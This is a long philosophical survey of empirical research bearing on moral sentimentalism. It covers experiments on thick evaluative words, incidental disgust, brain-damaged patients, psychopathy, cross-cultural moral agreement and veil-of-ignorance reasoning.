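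Väyrynen's evidence is also better for "chaste" and "lewd" than for "cruel". Many people reject the values that go with the first two words, but hardly anyone wants to describe an act as cruel without condemning it. He can reply that this is a fact about people, not about the word. Hare imagined someone for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun", and in a society full of such people "cruel" might become a compliment.

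### What speakers can take back

Philosophers on all sides of this debate rely on their own sense of what would sound odd. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, asked ordinary speakers instead. They used Paul Grice's test for distinguishing what a sentence means from what a speaker merely suggests by it. If you say that Zoe ate some of the cookies, you suggest that she left a few, but you can add that she may have eaten them all. You cannot, however, call something a couch and add that you are not calling it a piece of furniture. So if the condemnation in "rude" is only a suggestion, called a conversational implicature, speakers should be able to take it back.

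Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online and excluded 89 who failed a check on whether they understood the word "contradict". Most of the rest read sentences in which a speaker applied a thick word to someone's behaviour or character and then denied saying anything negative or positive. Six of the thick words were negative, including "cruel" and "rude", and six were positive, including "honest" and "friendly". The other participants read comparison sentences, including some about cookies and couches. Everyone rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

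| What the speaker took back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the literal meaning | It is a couch, but not necessarily furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour | "Rude" | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | "Rude" | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | "Friendly" | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour | "Friendly" | 5.98 |
| A suggestion made in most contexts | She ate some of the cookies, but perhaps all | 3.04 |
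| A suggestion made in a particular context | The chocolate is good value, but this is not advice to buy it | 2.70 |

The evaluations were almost as hard to take back as the literal meaning, and much harder to take back than the suggestions. This is good evidence against the view, which Blackburn sometimes seems to hold, that the evaluation is a conversational implicature. Ratings for negative words did not differ significantly from those for literal meaning. Calling someone's behaviour cruel and then taking back the criticism scored 8.05, close to the 8.07 for the couch example. But "honest", applied to behaviour, scored only 5.12, about halfway between the averages for literal meaning and for suggestions that hold in most contexts. "Courageous", the word in Hare's example of muting, scored 5.38.

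Willemsen and Reuter think the results favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results do not support that view over Väyrynen's. Väyrynen agrees that it sounds bad to call someone selfish and then bluntly deny any criticism. He claims only that speakers can set the evaluation aside in less direct ways, as in the remark about the carnival, and the experiment did not include sentences of that kind. Willemsen and Reuter themselves accept that speakers might presuppose the evaluation. A man who says he does not regret joining a party takes it for granted that he joined, and he too would sound confused if he then denied it.

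### Why praise is easier to withdraw

No theory of thick concepts had predicted the difference between positive and negative words. It may arise because people can easily think of someone who is honest to a fault, but not of someone who is cruel to just the right degree. This explanation fits single acts better than character, since an honest character is usually good to have, but the difference appeared for both. Listeners may also be less willing to let a speaker retract a criticism because it can damage someone's reputation.

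Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same difference between "good" and "bad". This is a problem for the test, because if the meaning of any word includes a positive evaluation, the meaning of "good" does. So the praise in "honest" may be part of the word's meaning even though speakers find it fairly easy to take back.

*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 700 native speakers each read one sentence. In the sentence, a speaker denied saying anything positive or negative and added that she meant the word "in a fully neutral way". The average contradiction rating for positive thick words was 4.90, close to the midpoint of 5, but few people chose a rating near the middle. The most common answers were 1 and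 9, so some people saw no contradiction while others saw a blatant one.

Willemsen and colleagues explain the split by what people expect of one another. We expect shop assistants to give the right change, so calling one honest for doing so may not be praise. In a second study, 340 people rated how far various behaviours departed from what they would expect. Behaviour described in negative terms averaged 1.66 points away from "exactly what I expect", compared with 0.91 for behaviour described in positive terms. In a third study, which used short stories, participants took a positive word as much stronger praise when the character had done more than anyone expected.

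This is a plausible account of why people can call someone honest without praising her. But people can evaluate without praising. An examiner who passes a learner driver may not be praising his driving, but she has judged that it meets a standard. Similarly, someone who calls the shop assistant honest may be saying that she behaved as she should. The speakers who saw no contradiction may have been thinking of this kind of judgement rather than a purely factual use of the word.

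The difference between positive and negative words may also be less general than it appeared. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) studied thick words in English, Dutch and Italian and found no reliable difference between positive and negative ones. It also compared thick words with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. The two groups behaved differently in tests that included taking back an evaluation, filling in a missing word and free association. So thick words are not just descriptive words with pleasant or unpleasant associations.

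Evidence from ordinary writing supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen searched large collections of text for adjectives that follow "truly" and "really". They found that these modifiers help distinguish evaluative words such as "courageous" and "awful" from plain descriptions such as "narrow", and from words such as "sunny", which only have pleasant associations.

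None of this shows whether Putnam is right or Elstein and Hurka are. If the evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel", speakers should find it hard to take back, whether or not it can be separated from the description. It also doesn't test shapelessness. To do that, researchers would have to teach people an unfamiliar community's word from examples, explain the word's point to only half of those people, and see whether the other half could apply it to new cases.

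Evidence about how people use words cannot show that evaluations are ever true, and neither can Reid's argument from language. But if condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel", an error theorist has to say that no regime has ever been cruel, and has to find another explanation for the rebellions that historians attribute to cruelty.

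## Psychological experiments on feeling and moral judgement

Even if condemnation is part of what "cruel" means, a person might call a regime cruel and feel nothing at the time. Psychologists have tested whether moral judgement depends on feeling by changing people's feelings and by studying people whose feelings are blunted. Their results have different implications for two versions of sentimentalism.

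According to the causal version, thinking about an act arouses a feeling, and the feeling produces the verdict. If so, weakening a hearer's anger at the partner who sold the merchant's secrets, without changing what the hearer believes about the sale, should make him condemn the partner less. According to the constitutive version, the verdict is the feeling, or at least contains it, so someone who feels nothing can say "That was wrong" but cannot make the judgement. One can accept the causal version alone, since a feeling can cause a belief without being part of it, as when a toothache causes the belief that a tooth is decaying. Hume seems to have gone further and treated the feeling as the verdict itself.

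Both versions require the feeling to come from contemplating the act, so neither predicts that any passing mood will change a verdict. Hume would have wanted a spectator to correct for a bad smell in the room just as he corrects for distance. Psychologists still had a practical reason to study passing moods. People usually get angry about an act because they already think someone has done wrong, so it is hard to make them angry without that thought. Disgust is easier to produce separately, because something like a rotting carcass can disgust people who don't think anyone has done wrong.

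### Disgust from an unrelated source

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who presents his theory as a descendant of Hume's, argues that flashes of feeling cause most moral judgements and that people reason mainly to defend verdicts they have already reached. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, recruited people who were easy to hypnotise and told them that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then rated misdeeds in short stories, such as a politician taking bribes while condemning corruption. They judged the same behaviour more harshly when the story contained their word.

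Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*, produced disgust in four other ways. They sprayed a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. The smell made verdicts harsher, but the other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. In a pilot study, they also had people plunge an arm into something slimy, but this made no difference.

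Later attempts often failed. One team trained people to associate the word "part" with disgust, much as Wheatley and Haidt had done by hypnosis, and found no effect on their moral judgements. Landy and Goodwin's *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) collected 50 experiments with roughly 5,000 participants, including many unpublished ones. It measured the effect by *d*, the difference between the disgusted and control groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

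| Experiments | Number | Effect of disgust (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 31 | 0.17 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 |
| All | 50 | 0.11 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | 31, plus 10 estimated | −0.01 |

The correction adds results that seem to be missing because small studies with disappointing outcomes tend to go unpublished. Without it, disgust accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's verdicts. Even that may overstate the effect of disgust, because the film scene might make viewers disapprove of the addict, and the filthy desk might make people disapprove of the experimenter. Either would put them in a condemning frame of mind before they read the stories.

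Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgement more than disgusting pictures or memories did, largely because of one experiment from 2011. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and reported an effect size of 1.09 for the bitter drink compared with water. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. Participants rated the bitter drink 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, against 1.36 for water. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average moral wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. Some analyses found slightly harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after water, but the punch had at least as large an effect, so disgust is probably not the explanation.

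Other unpleasant experiences may affect moral judgement as much as disgust does. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had some people hold a hand in imitation vomit and others in ice water. The ice-water group gave the most severe judgements.

There is better evidence that people who are easily disgusted also tend to judge others severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23. *Age and moral disgust* (2025) reports the same tendency in a newer experiment, whatever the age of the person in the story. But a correlation does not show that disgust causes severity. Landy and Goodwin suggest that severe people may notice more dirt because they are quick to notice wrongdoing, such as a neighbour failing to clean up after his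 dog. Or perhaps some people react strongly to everything. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts harsh moral verdicts, and that disgust-sensitive people are more extreme in evaluations that have nothing to do with morals.

A sentimentalist can accept all these null results. They show that nausea from a drink has little or no influence on what people think of a corrupt politician, and Hume never claimed that it did. Landy and Goodwin grant that the judgement may come mostly from anger at the politician himself, and none of these experiments altered that anger. A large effect would not have refuted the rationalists either, since they can admit that nausea distorts moral judgement, just as tiredness distorts arithmetic. The results do count against Haidt, because experiments of this kind were arguably his best evidence that feelings cause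 moral judgements.

### Verdicts that people cannot defend

Haidt also relied on what he called moral dumbfounding. In his best-known story, a brother and sister have sex once and neither of them comes to any harm. People who condemned the pair often could not give a reason that survived the interviewer's objections, but they did not change their minds. Haidt's explanation was that they felt a flash of revulsion and knew "intuitively" that the act was wrong. His argument is roughly this:

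1. If people had reached the verdict by reasoning, they could say what their reasons were, and would give it up when those reasons failed.
2. They cannot say what their reasons were, and they do not give it up.
3. So they did not reach the verdict by reasoning.

The first premise is doubtful. English speakers know at once that "the red big barn" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule about the order of adjectives, and nobody concludes that their judgement comes from revulsion. Daniel Jacobson, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, also doubts the second premise. Some people told Haidt that incest is unnatural, and he did not count this as a reason. It may be a bad reason, but many people hold it. Others may have had a good reason that they could not put into words, which is that the brother and sister took an enormous emotional risk. Taking that risk could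 be wrong even though things turned out well, just as driving drunk is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Some participants may not have believed that nobody would be hurt, so a researcher would need to check this before calling them dumbfounded.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not support the view that moral judgement comes from feeling rather than understanding. A person who finds a moral principle self-evident has no further reason to offer, so Price and Reid would have expected some people to be dumbfounded. Haidt's evidence is more of a problem for Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral judgement resulted mostly from deliberate reasoning.

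Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 experiment in which Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman tested the role of revulsion more directly. In the stories they used, someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm to another person, which set disgust against sympathy. If the stronger feeling determined the verdict, participants who felt more disgust than sympathy should have rejected the incest, but their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm. This is hard for Haidt to explain but not for Hume, who thought that reason has to establish the effects of an act before feeling responds to them. The experiment cannot rule out that people convinced themselves incest is harmful because it revolted them.

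### Patients with damaged emotions

A proper test of Hume's theory would require a researcher to weaken the feeling that an act arouses without changing the person's understanding of the act. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, comes close to this. Patients with such damage usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt.

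Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six of these patients. Five of the six had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and none showed the normal skin-sweat response to disturbing pictures. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage in other parts of the brain. Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, 21 of which involved harming somebody directly and personally.

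In 13 of these 21 situations, there was a serious case for doing the harm, and healthy people disagreed about it. For example, a parent could smother a baby to save several other people. Across the 13, the odds that one of the six patients would say yes were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. In the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it, practically everyone in the comparison groups said no, and the six patients said no every time. The patients also answered normally when the harm was less direct, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one.

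The answers about smothering support the causal version, at least for some judgements, as does other research. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) describes a study in which healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to a dilemma were less willing to endorse the harm, while patients with this kind of brain damage showed no such response before endorsing it. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more emotionally aroused than other people and less willing to harm one person for the sake of several.

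The answers about abandoning the baby count against the constitutive version. An independent group had rated the actions in both sets of situations as about equally upsetting, so if each verdict were simply a feeling, the patients should have had trouble with both. But their feelings were weak, not absent, and a weak feeling may be enough when there is no argument for the other side. They also still had plenty of anger. In a game where one player offers to split some money with another, such patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that altered emotion is too simple an explanation for both results, though Koenigs and colleagues reply that an insult to oneself and an injury to a stranger arouse different feelings.

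The damage may also affect more than feeling. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), these patients tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the agent's intentions. A rationalist could say that they judge differently because they overlook a morally important fact.

Psychologists often attribute the choice to sacrifice one person for several to reason, and the refusal to emotion. Hume would have rejected this contrast. On his theory, a patient who had lost all feeling for others would have no preference between saving five people and saving one, and so would not become a utilitarian. If the patients sincerely preferred to save more lives, Hume would have to say that they still cared about those lives, or that they were repeating a rule they had learned.

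### Psychopathy

Psychopaths have little empathy or guilt and are often charming, dishonest and impulsive. They are a harder case than the six patients for the view that feeling is essential to moral judgement, because the patients had all grown up with ordinary feelings before their injuries and psychopaths generally have not.

In 1995 James Blair gave psychopaths in psychiatric hospitals a test, devised by psychologists for children, of whether a person can tell rules that an authority can suspend from rules that it can't. Even three-year-olds will usually say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair's psychopaths could not reliably make this distinction. A popular explanation is that they did not see another person's suffering as a reason that no authority can cancel.

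However, as *Psychopaths and blame* points out, the psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. If they had no grasp of morality, we might have expected them to treat hair-pulling like talking in class. Instead they treated talking in class like hair-pulling, perhaps because people locked up in a hospital want to look reformed. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) made participants choose between the two categories, in a format designed to make this strategy less useful. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, although some of its components did. This is better evidence than Blair's study, which had a small sample.

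Results from other tests are similar. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several, and others used Kohlberg's method of asking which considerations matter most in a hard case. The correlation between psychopathy and abnormal answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

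Even these figures may make psychopaths look more abnormal than they are. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice and counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of abnormality, though many utilitarian philosophers would make the same choice. On the other hand, the figures may understate how abnormal psychopaths are, because most of the participants were students or members of the public who scored higher or lower on a questionnaire, and few of them can have been as unfeeling as the people Blair studied.

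The wording of the question seems to matter a good deal. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students, for a set of dilemmas, both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. This is roughly what Reid or Price would predict if feeling mainly helps people act on judgements they reach in some other way. It also casts doubt on the brain-damage study, in which the researchers asked only "Would you…?", because the patients may have been saying what they would do, not what they thought was right.

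### Whether the verdicts are borrowed

A defender of the constitutive version can reply that people with blunted feelings are repeating other people's verdicts. A colour-blind man can correctly say that ripe tomatoes are red, but he relies on people who can see the colour. A psychopath may similarly have learned which acts people call wrong. Koenigs and colleagues themselves suggest that their patients relied on explicit rules. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) also points out that someone can reject an act because he knows a rule forbids it, without responding to the victim's distress. Brain scans seem to support this. When making moral judgements, people low in psychopathy rely more on processes centred on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while people high in psychopathy rely more on areas associated with abstract reasoning.

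The scans show at most that the two groups reach their verdicts differently. A rationalist will say that someone who condemns cruelty by abstract reasoning has made a moral judgement of the best kind. To show that a verdict is borrowed, we need evidence that it depends on what other people think.

Unfamiliar cases could provide this evidence. The colour-blind man will make mistakes about a fruit that nobody has described to him. If psychopaths have merely memorised other people's verdicts, they should do well with theft and murder but badly with a strange new form of cruelty. People with ordinary feelings would have to agree almost unanimously about the cases, because otherwise there would be no normal answer for psychopaths to miss. The dilemma about smothering the baby does not meet this condition. Even a psychopath who did well might have worked out the answer from general rules learned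 from others, as might a language model trained on human writing.

A second way is to ask people separately for their own verdict and for society's. A person who only borrows verdicts should give the same answer to both questions. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards. If so, their own verdicts are not just reports of what they take society to think. But standards that differ from society's need not be moral ones, since a man who says lying is acceptable when it benefits him may only be telling us what he is willing to do.

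The reply is worthless if its defenders call a verdict borrowed whenever the person feels nothing. No experiment could then count against the constitutive version, just as no dissenter can count against the convergence assumption if we classify every dissenter as abnormal. To avoid this, a defender has to say in advance how an unfeeling person would have to perform to show that he was judging for himself.

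Sentimentalists could also give up the claim that every verdict contains a feeling and say, as Hume does on Mackie's reading, that a verdict is a belief about how a suitable spectator would feel. A psychopath can hold such a belief on the evidence of what other people say, just as a colour-blind man can believe that tomatoes look red to others. This version of sentimentalism is consistent with all the experiments, but it implies that a person can make a moral judgement without being moved by it at all.

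Marshall and colleagues report that some researchers think psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. If those researchers are right, a moral judgement can leave a person completely unmoved. That would undermine Hume's premise that moral judgements influence what people do, and he would have to restrict it to people who have the usual feelings. A rationalist could then accept the premise and explain the influence by those feelings, while still holding that reason alone produced the judgement.

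## Evidence on whether informed and impartial people agree

Leaving out people who lack the usual feelings does not settle whether everyone else agrees. A survey would not settle it either, because the convergence assumption is about people who know the facts, have no stake in the case and are psychologically normal, and most respondents meet these conditions only in part. If opinion about the minister who rebuilt the harbours were evenly divided, some of his critics might own ships next door, and some of his supporters might never have heard of the fishing villages. Agreement would not prove much either, because people who agree may all be making the same mistake, as the ancient Athenians may have done when they largely accepted the killing of newborn children.

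No study meets all three conditions, but researchers have approximated some of them. Some studies describe the same act to everyone, which roughly equalises what participants know about it. Others try to remove self-interest, give participants more facts and time to discuss them, or test professional philosophers, who ought to be good at ignoring irrelevant details. If the convergence assumption is true, people should disagree less when a study meets the conditions more closely.

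### What nearly every society praises

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They found 962 judgements, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of his victims. In seven other passages, though, the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". John Locke had claimed that almost every moral rule is condemned in some society.

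This result follows partly from the method. The coders counted a passage as favourable if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", and the word "brave" already expresses approval. Hume had warned that such agreement can be partly a matter of words. The accounts also rarely covered all seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, but approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine.

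They did not measure which value people put first when two conflict, but their impression was that societies differed. Some seemed to put family before group and others group before family, and in some the duty of revenge outweighed the wish to keep the group united.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the survey, pointed out that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little to do with cooperation, so agreement about the seven values is not agreement about morals in general. Curry and colleagues also found approval of deference to superiors, one of the seven, in 35 societies. This is awkward for Hume, who dismissed humility, a similar though not identical trait, as one of the "monkish virtues".

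### Different verdicts on the same facts

Richard Brandt, whose objection to ideal observer theory relied on differences in upbringing, had looked for real examples of such differences among the Hopi. During his fieldwork for *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that might explain this, such as the belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and tentatively concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different attitudes to the same facts.

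A case like this would refute the convergence assumption if the facts were the same, but Brandt could rule out only the explanations of the disagreement that he thought of. Someone who knows that a bird feels pain may never have imagined the pain vividly, as Firth's ideal observer would. The difference may also have been smaller than it looked, since many white Americans hooked fish for fun.

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts that are offensive but harm nobody. In one story, someone cleans a toilet with a flag, and in another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of custom or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong, and their feelings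 about an act predicted their verdicts better than their opinions about how harmful it was. Haidt later wrote that social class had made much more difference than country.

Nobody who heard about the flag stood to gain or lose from it, so self-interest does not easily explain the split. A disagreement about harm does not seem to explain it either. A defender of the convergence assumption could say that education had freed the students from prejudice, or equally that it had blunted a normal sense of respect. Unless he has an independent way of choosing between these explanations, he is just calling whichever side he disagrees with abnormal.

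Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested the seemingly more basic principle that it is worse to do harm on purpose than by accident. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small traditional communities such as hunter-gatherers and herders. Each interviewee heard about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. When that person acted deliberately or had a motive, the odds of a verdict one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high. The difference was largest in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village, but it was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

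The ten societies agreed about some excuses. People in all of them were much more lenient towards someone who struck an attacker in self-defence, or who struck a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. None of the societies excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people toughens them up.

Some of the variation may arise because people are answering different questions. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They seem to ignore intention, because they expect a catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But Astuti and Bloch found that they understand that a couple who did not know is less to blame, and are also thinking about a separate and more troubling matter, the threat that incest poses to society.

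Someone on Yasawa who calls the accidental poisoning of a well "very bad" might likewise be thinking of the dead villagers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Barrett and colleagues also asked whether the person who poisoned the well should be punished and what others would think of him, and the answers to all three questions were correlated. Another possibility is that people on Yasawa distrust claims about intention, since some Pacific societies discourage speculation about why others act as they do. If so, the islanders did not accept the same facts as people in Los Angeles, even though they heard the same story.

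In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked online volunteers whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. They collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in a group of mostly Latin American countries. The volunteers were mostly young men, so they do not represent their countries well. Still, the pattern resembles what Curry and colleagues suspected, that people share a value but differ over how much it counts.

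Agreement that it is better to save more people seems to be common. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a farming population in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, an overwhelming majority of lay people would send a lifeboat to five people rather than one, although some philosophers recommend tossing a coin.

### Setting self-interest aside

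*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people in five small-scale societies and two large ones generally condemned a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. This counts against Hume's view that people ordinarily correct their moral judgements for distance, but not against the convergence assumption, because people who do not make that correction are not impartial in his sense.

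Experimenters have tried to make people more impartial by using the "veil of ignorance", a device that the American philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. He proposed that we choose the principles of a just society without knowing whether we will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied the idea to particular dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person in front of it. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six and said what they would want for their own sake. Pushing would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. They then judged the dilemma in its ordinary form, and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

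To check whether the exercise worked just by making people think about probabilities, Huang and colleagues gave 735 people a dilemma about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which is fair because ten people are involved, and others a nine in ten chance. Those with the fair odds were more likely to approve of saving the pedestrians.

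Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, used a dilemma in which participants had an obvious interest. A hospital has one ventilator left when a 65-year-old patient arrives, followed moments later by a 25-year-old. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In the larger of their two experiments, 1,256 Americans said whether the doctor may give it to the younger patient.

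| Age of participant | Approved without the veil exercise | Approved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |
| All | 53% | 61% |

Among participants who did the exercise, the gap between young and old disappeared. Only 37 of them were older participants, so the true figure for that age group could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%, but the change is large and in the direction you would expect if self-interest had been biasing them. This is the best experimental evidence that impartiality reduces moral disagreement.

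The exercise reduced disagreement between age groups but hardly reduced disagreement between individuals. Two participants chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time without the exercise and 47.5% of the time after it. Nearly four in ten participants of every age still thought it wrong to pass over the older patient, so age does not explain their view.

The veil may also not hide everything it should. When participants said what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being either patient, 83% of the youngest group but only 62% of the oldest wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator. Attitudes to risk could also affect the choice. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that Rawls reached his own principles by assuming that people behind the veil are pessimistic and cautious. A bolder person might choose differently and be just as impartial. People behind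 the veil also consider what they want for themselves, whereas Hume asked them to sympathise with those affected.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* reasonably proposes that a verdict gains support if people behind the veil dominantly favour it, but a majority of 61% is hardly dominant. The ventilator case also does not separate consequentialism from maximin, Rawls's principle of making the worst position as good as possible. Dying at 25 is the worst outcome in the case, so maximin favours the younger patient as well.

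Other experiments do set the two principles against each other, and many people choose maximin. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* found that ordinary people who reasoned impartially supported maximin. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants divided harm without a veil. On 59% of trials, they accepted more total harm so that no single person would bear a disproportionate share. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) found that the veil's effect on dilemmas about self-driving cars seemed to depend on a detail as small as the order in which they revealed the information.

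The most troubling result for the convergence assumption comes from a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, described in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*. Participants could act selfishly or pursue one of two ideals of fairness, equality or efficiency. Kurschilgen asked some of them to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they chose. They became less selfish but also more polarised, because believers in equality and believers in efficiency each followed their own ideal more closely. Selfish choices had previously hidden this moral disagreement. Telling participants what their peers had chosen did not reduce the polarisation.

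### More facts and more discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they were better informed. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing notes, let them question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. In *America in One Room*, held in 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues, including immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them.

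The participants' remaining differences could be factual, since a weekend is too short to learn health policy thoroughly. Because they talked to one another, they may also have moved closer partly out of politeness. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion in deliberative polls tended to produce a different kind of agreement, about what the dispute was over. For example, people may come to see a dispute about hospitals as a choice between lower taxes and shorter waiting times, but still disagree about how much of each they want.

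PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (January 2025) describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng and colleagues had people reflect on their reasons before judging a set of 48 dilemmas. Reflection alone made them more responsive to moral rules but not to consequences, whereas the veil had made people keener to save more lives. Both procedures seem to improve judgement, so if they push people in different directions, it is unclear which verdict a fully reflective and impartial person would reach.

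Experience also affects moral judgement. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports an experiment in which 834 people in Britain made a series of moral decisions and learned how each turned out. Weighing costs and benefits tended to succeed for about half of them, and following rules tended to succeed for the rest. Across the paper's experiments, the outcomes people saw influenced how much they relied on each approach. This could explain why sensible people with different histories disagree, but it does not threaten the convergence assumption, because a fully informed person would know about both sets of outcomes. Brandt's two observers are a harder case for that assumption, since each already knows everything about the other's upbringing.

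### Whether experts give stable verdicts

An informed and impartial person's own judgements should at least be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them judged two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one, someone can flip a switch to send the boxcar towards a single person. In the other, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor.

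The order of the dilemmas substantially affected participants' judgements. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 if they judged it first and 4.2 if they judged it second. Philosophers were as susceptible to order as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when the switch came first, but 56% did so when it came second. Requiring participants to pause and telling them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce this effect.

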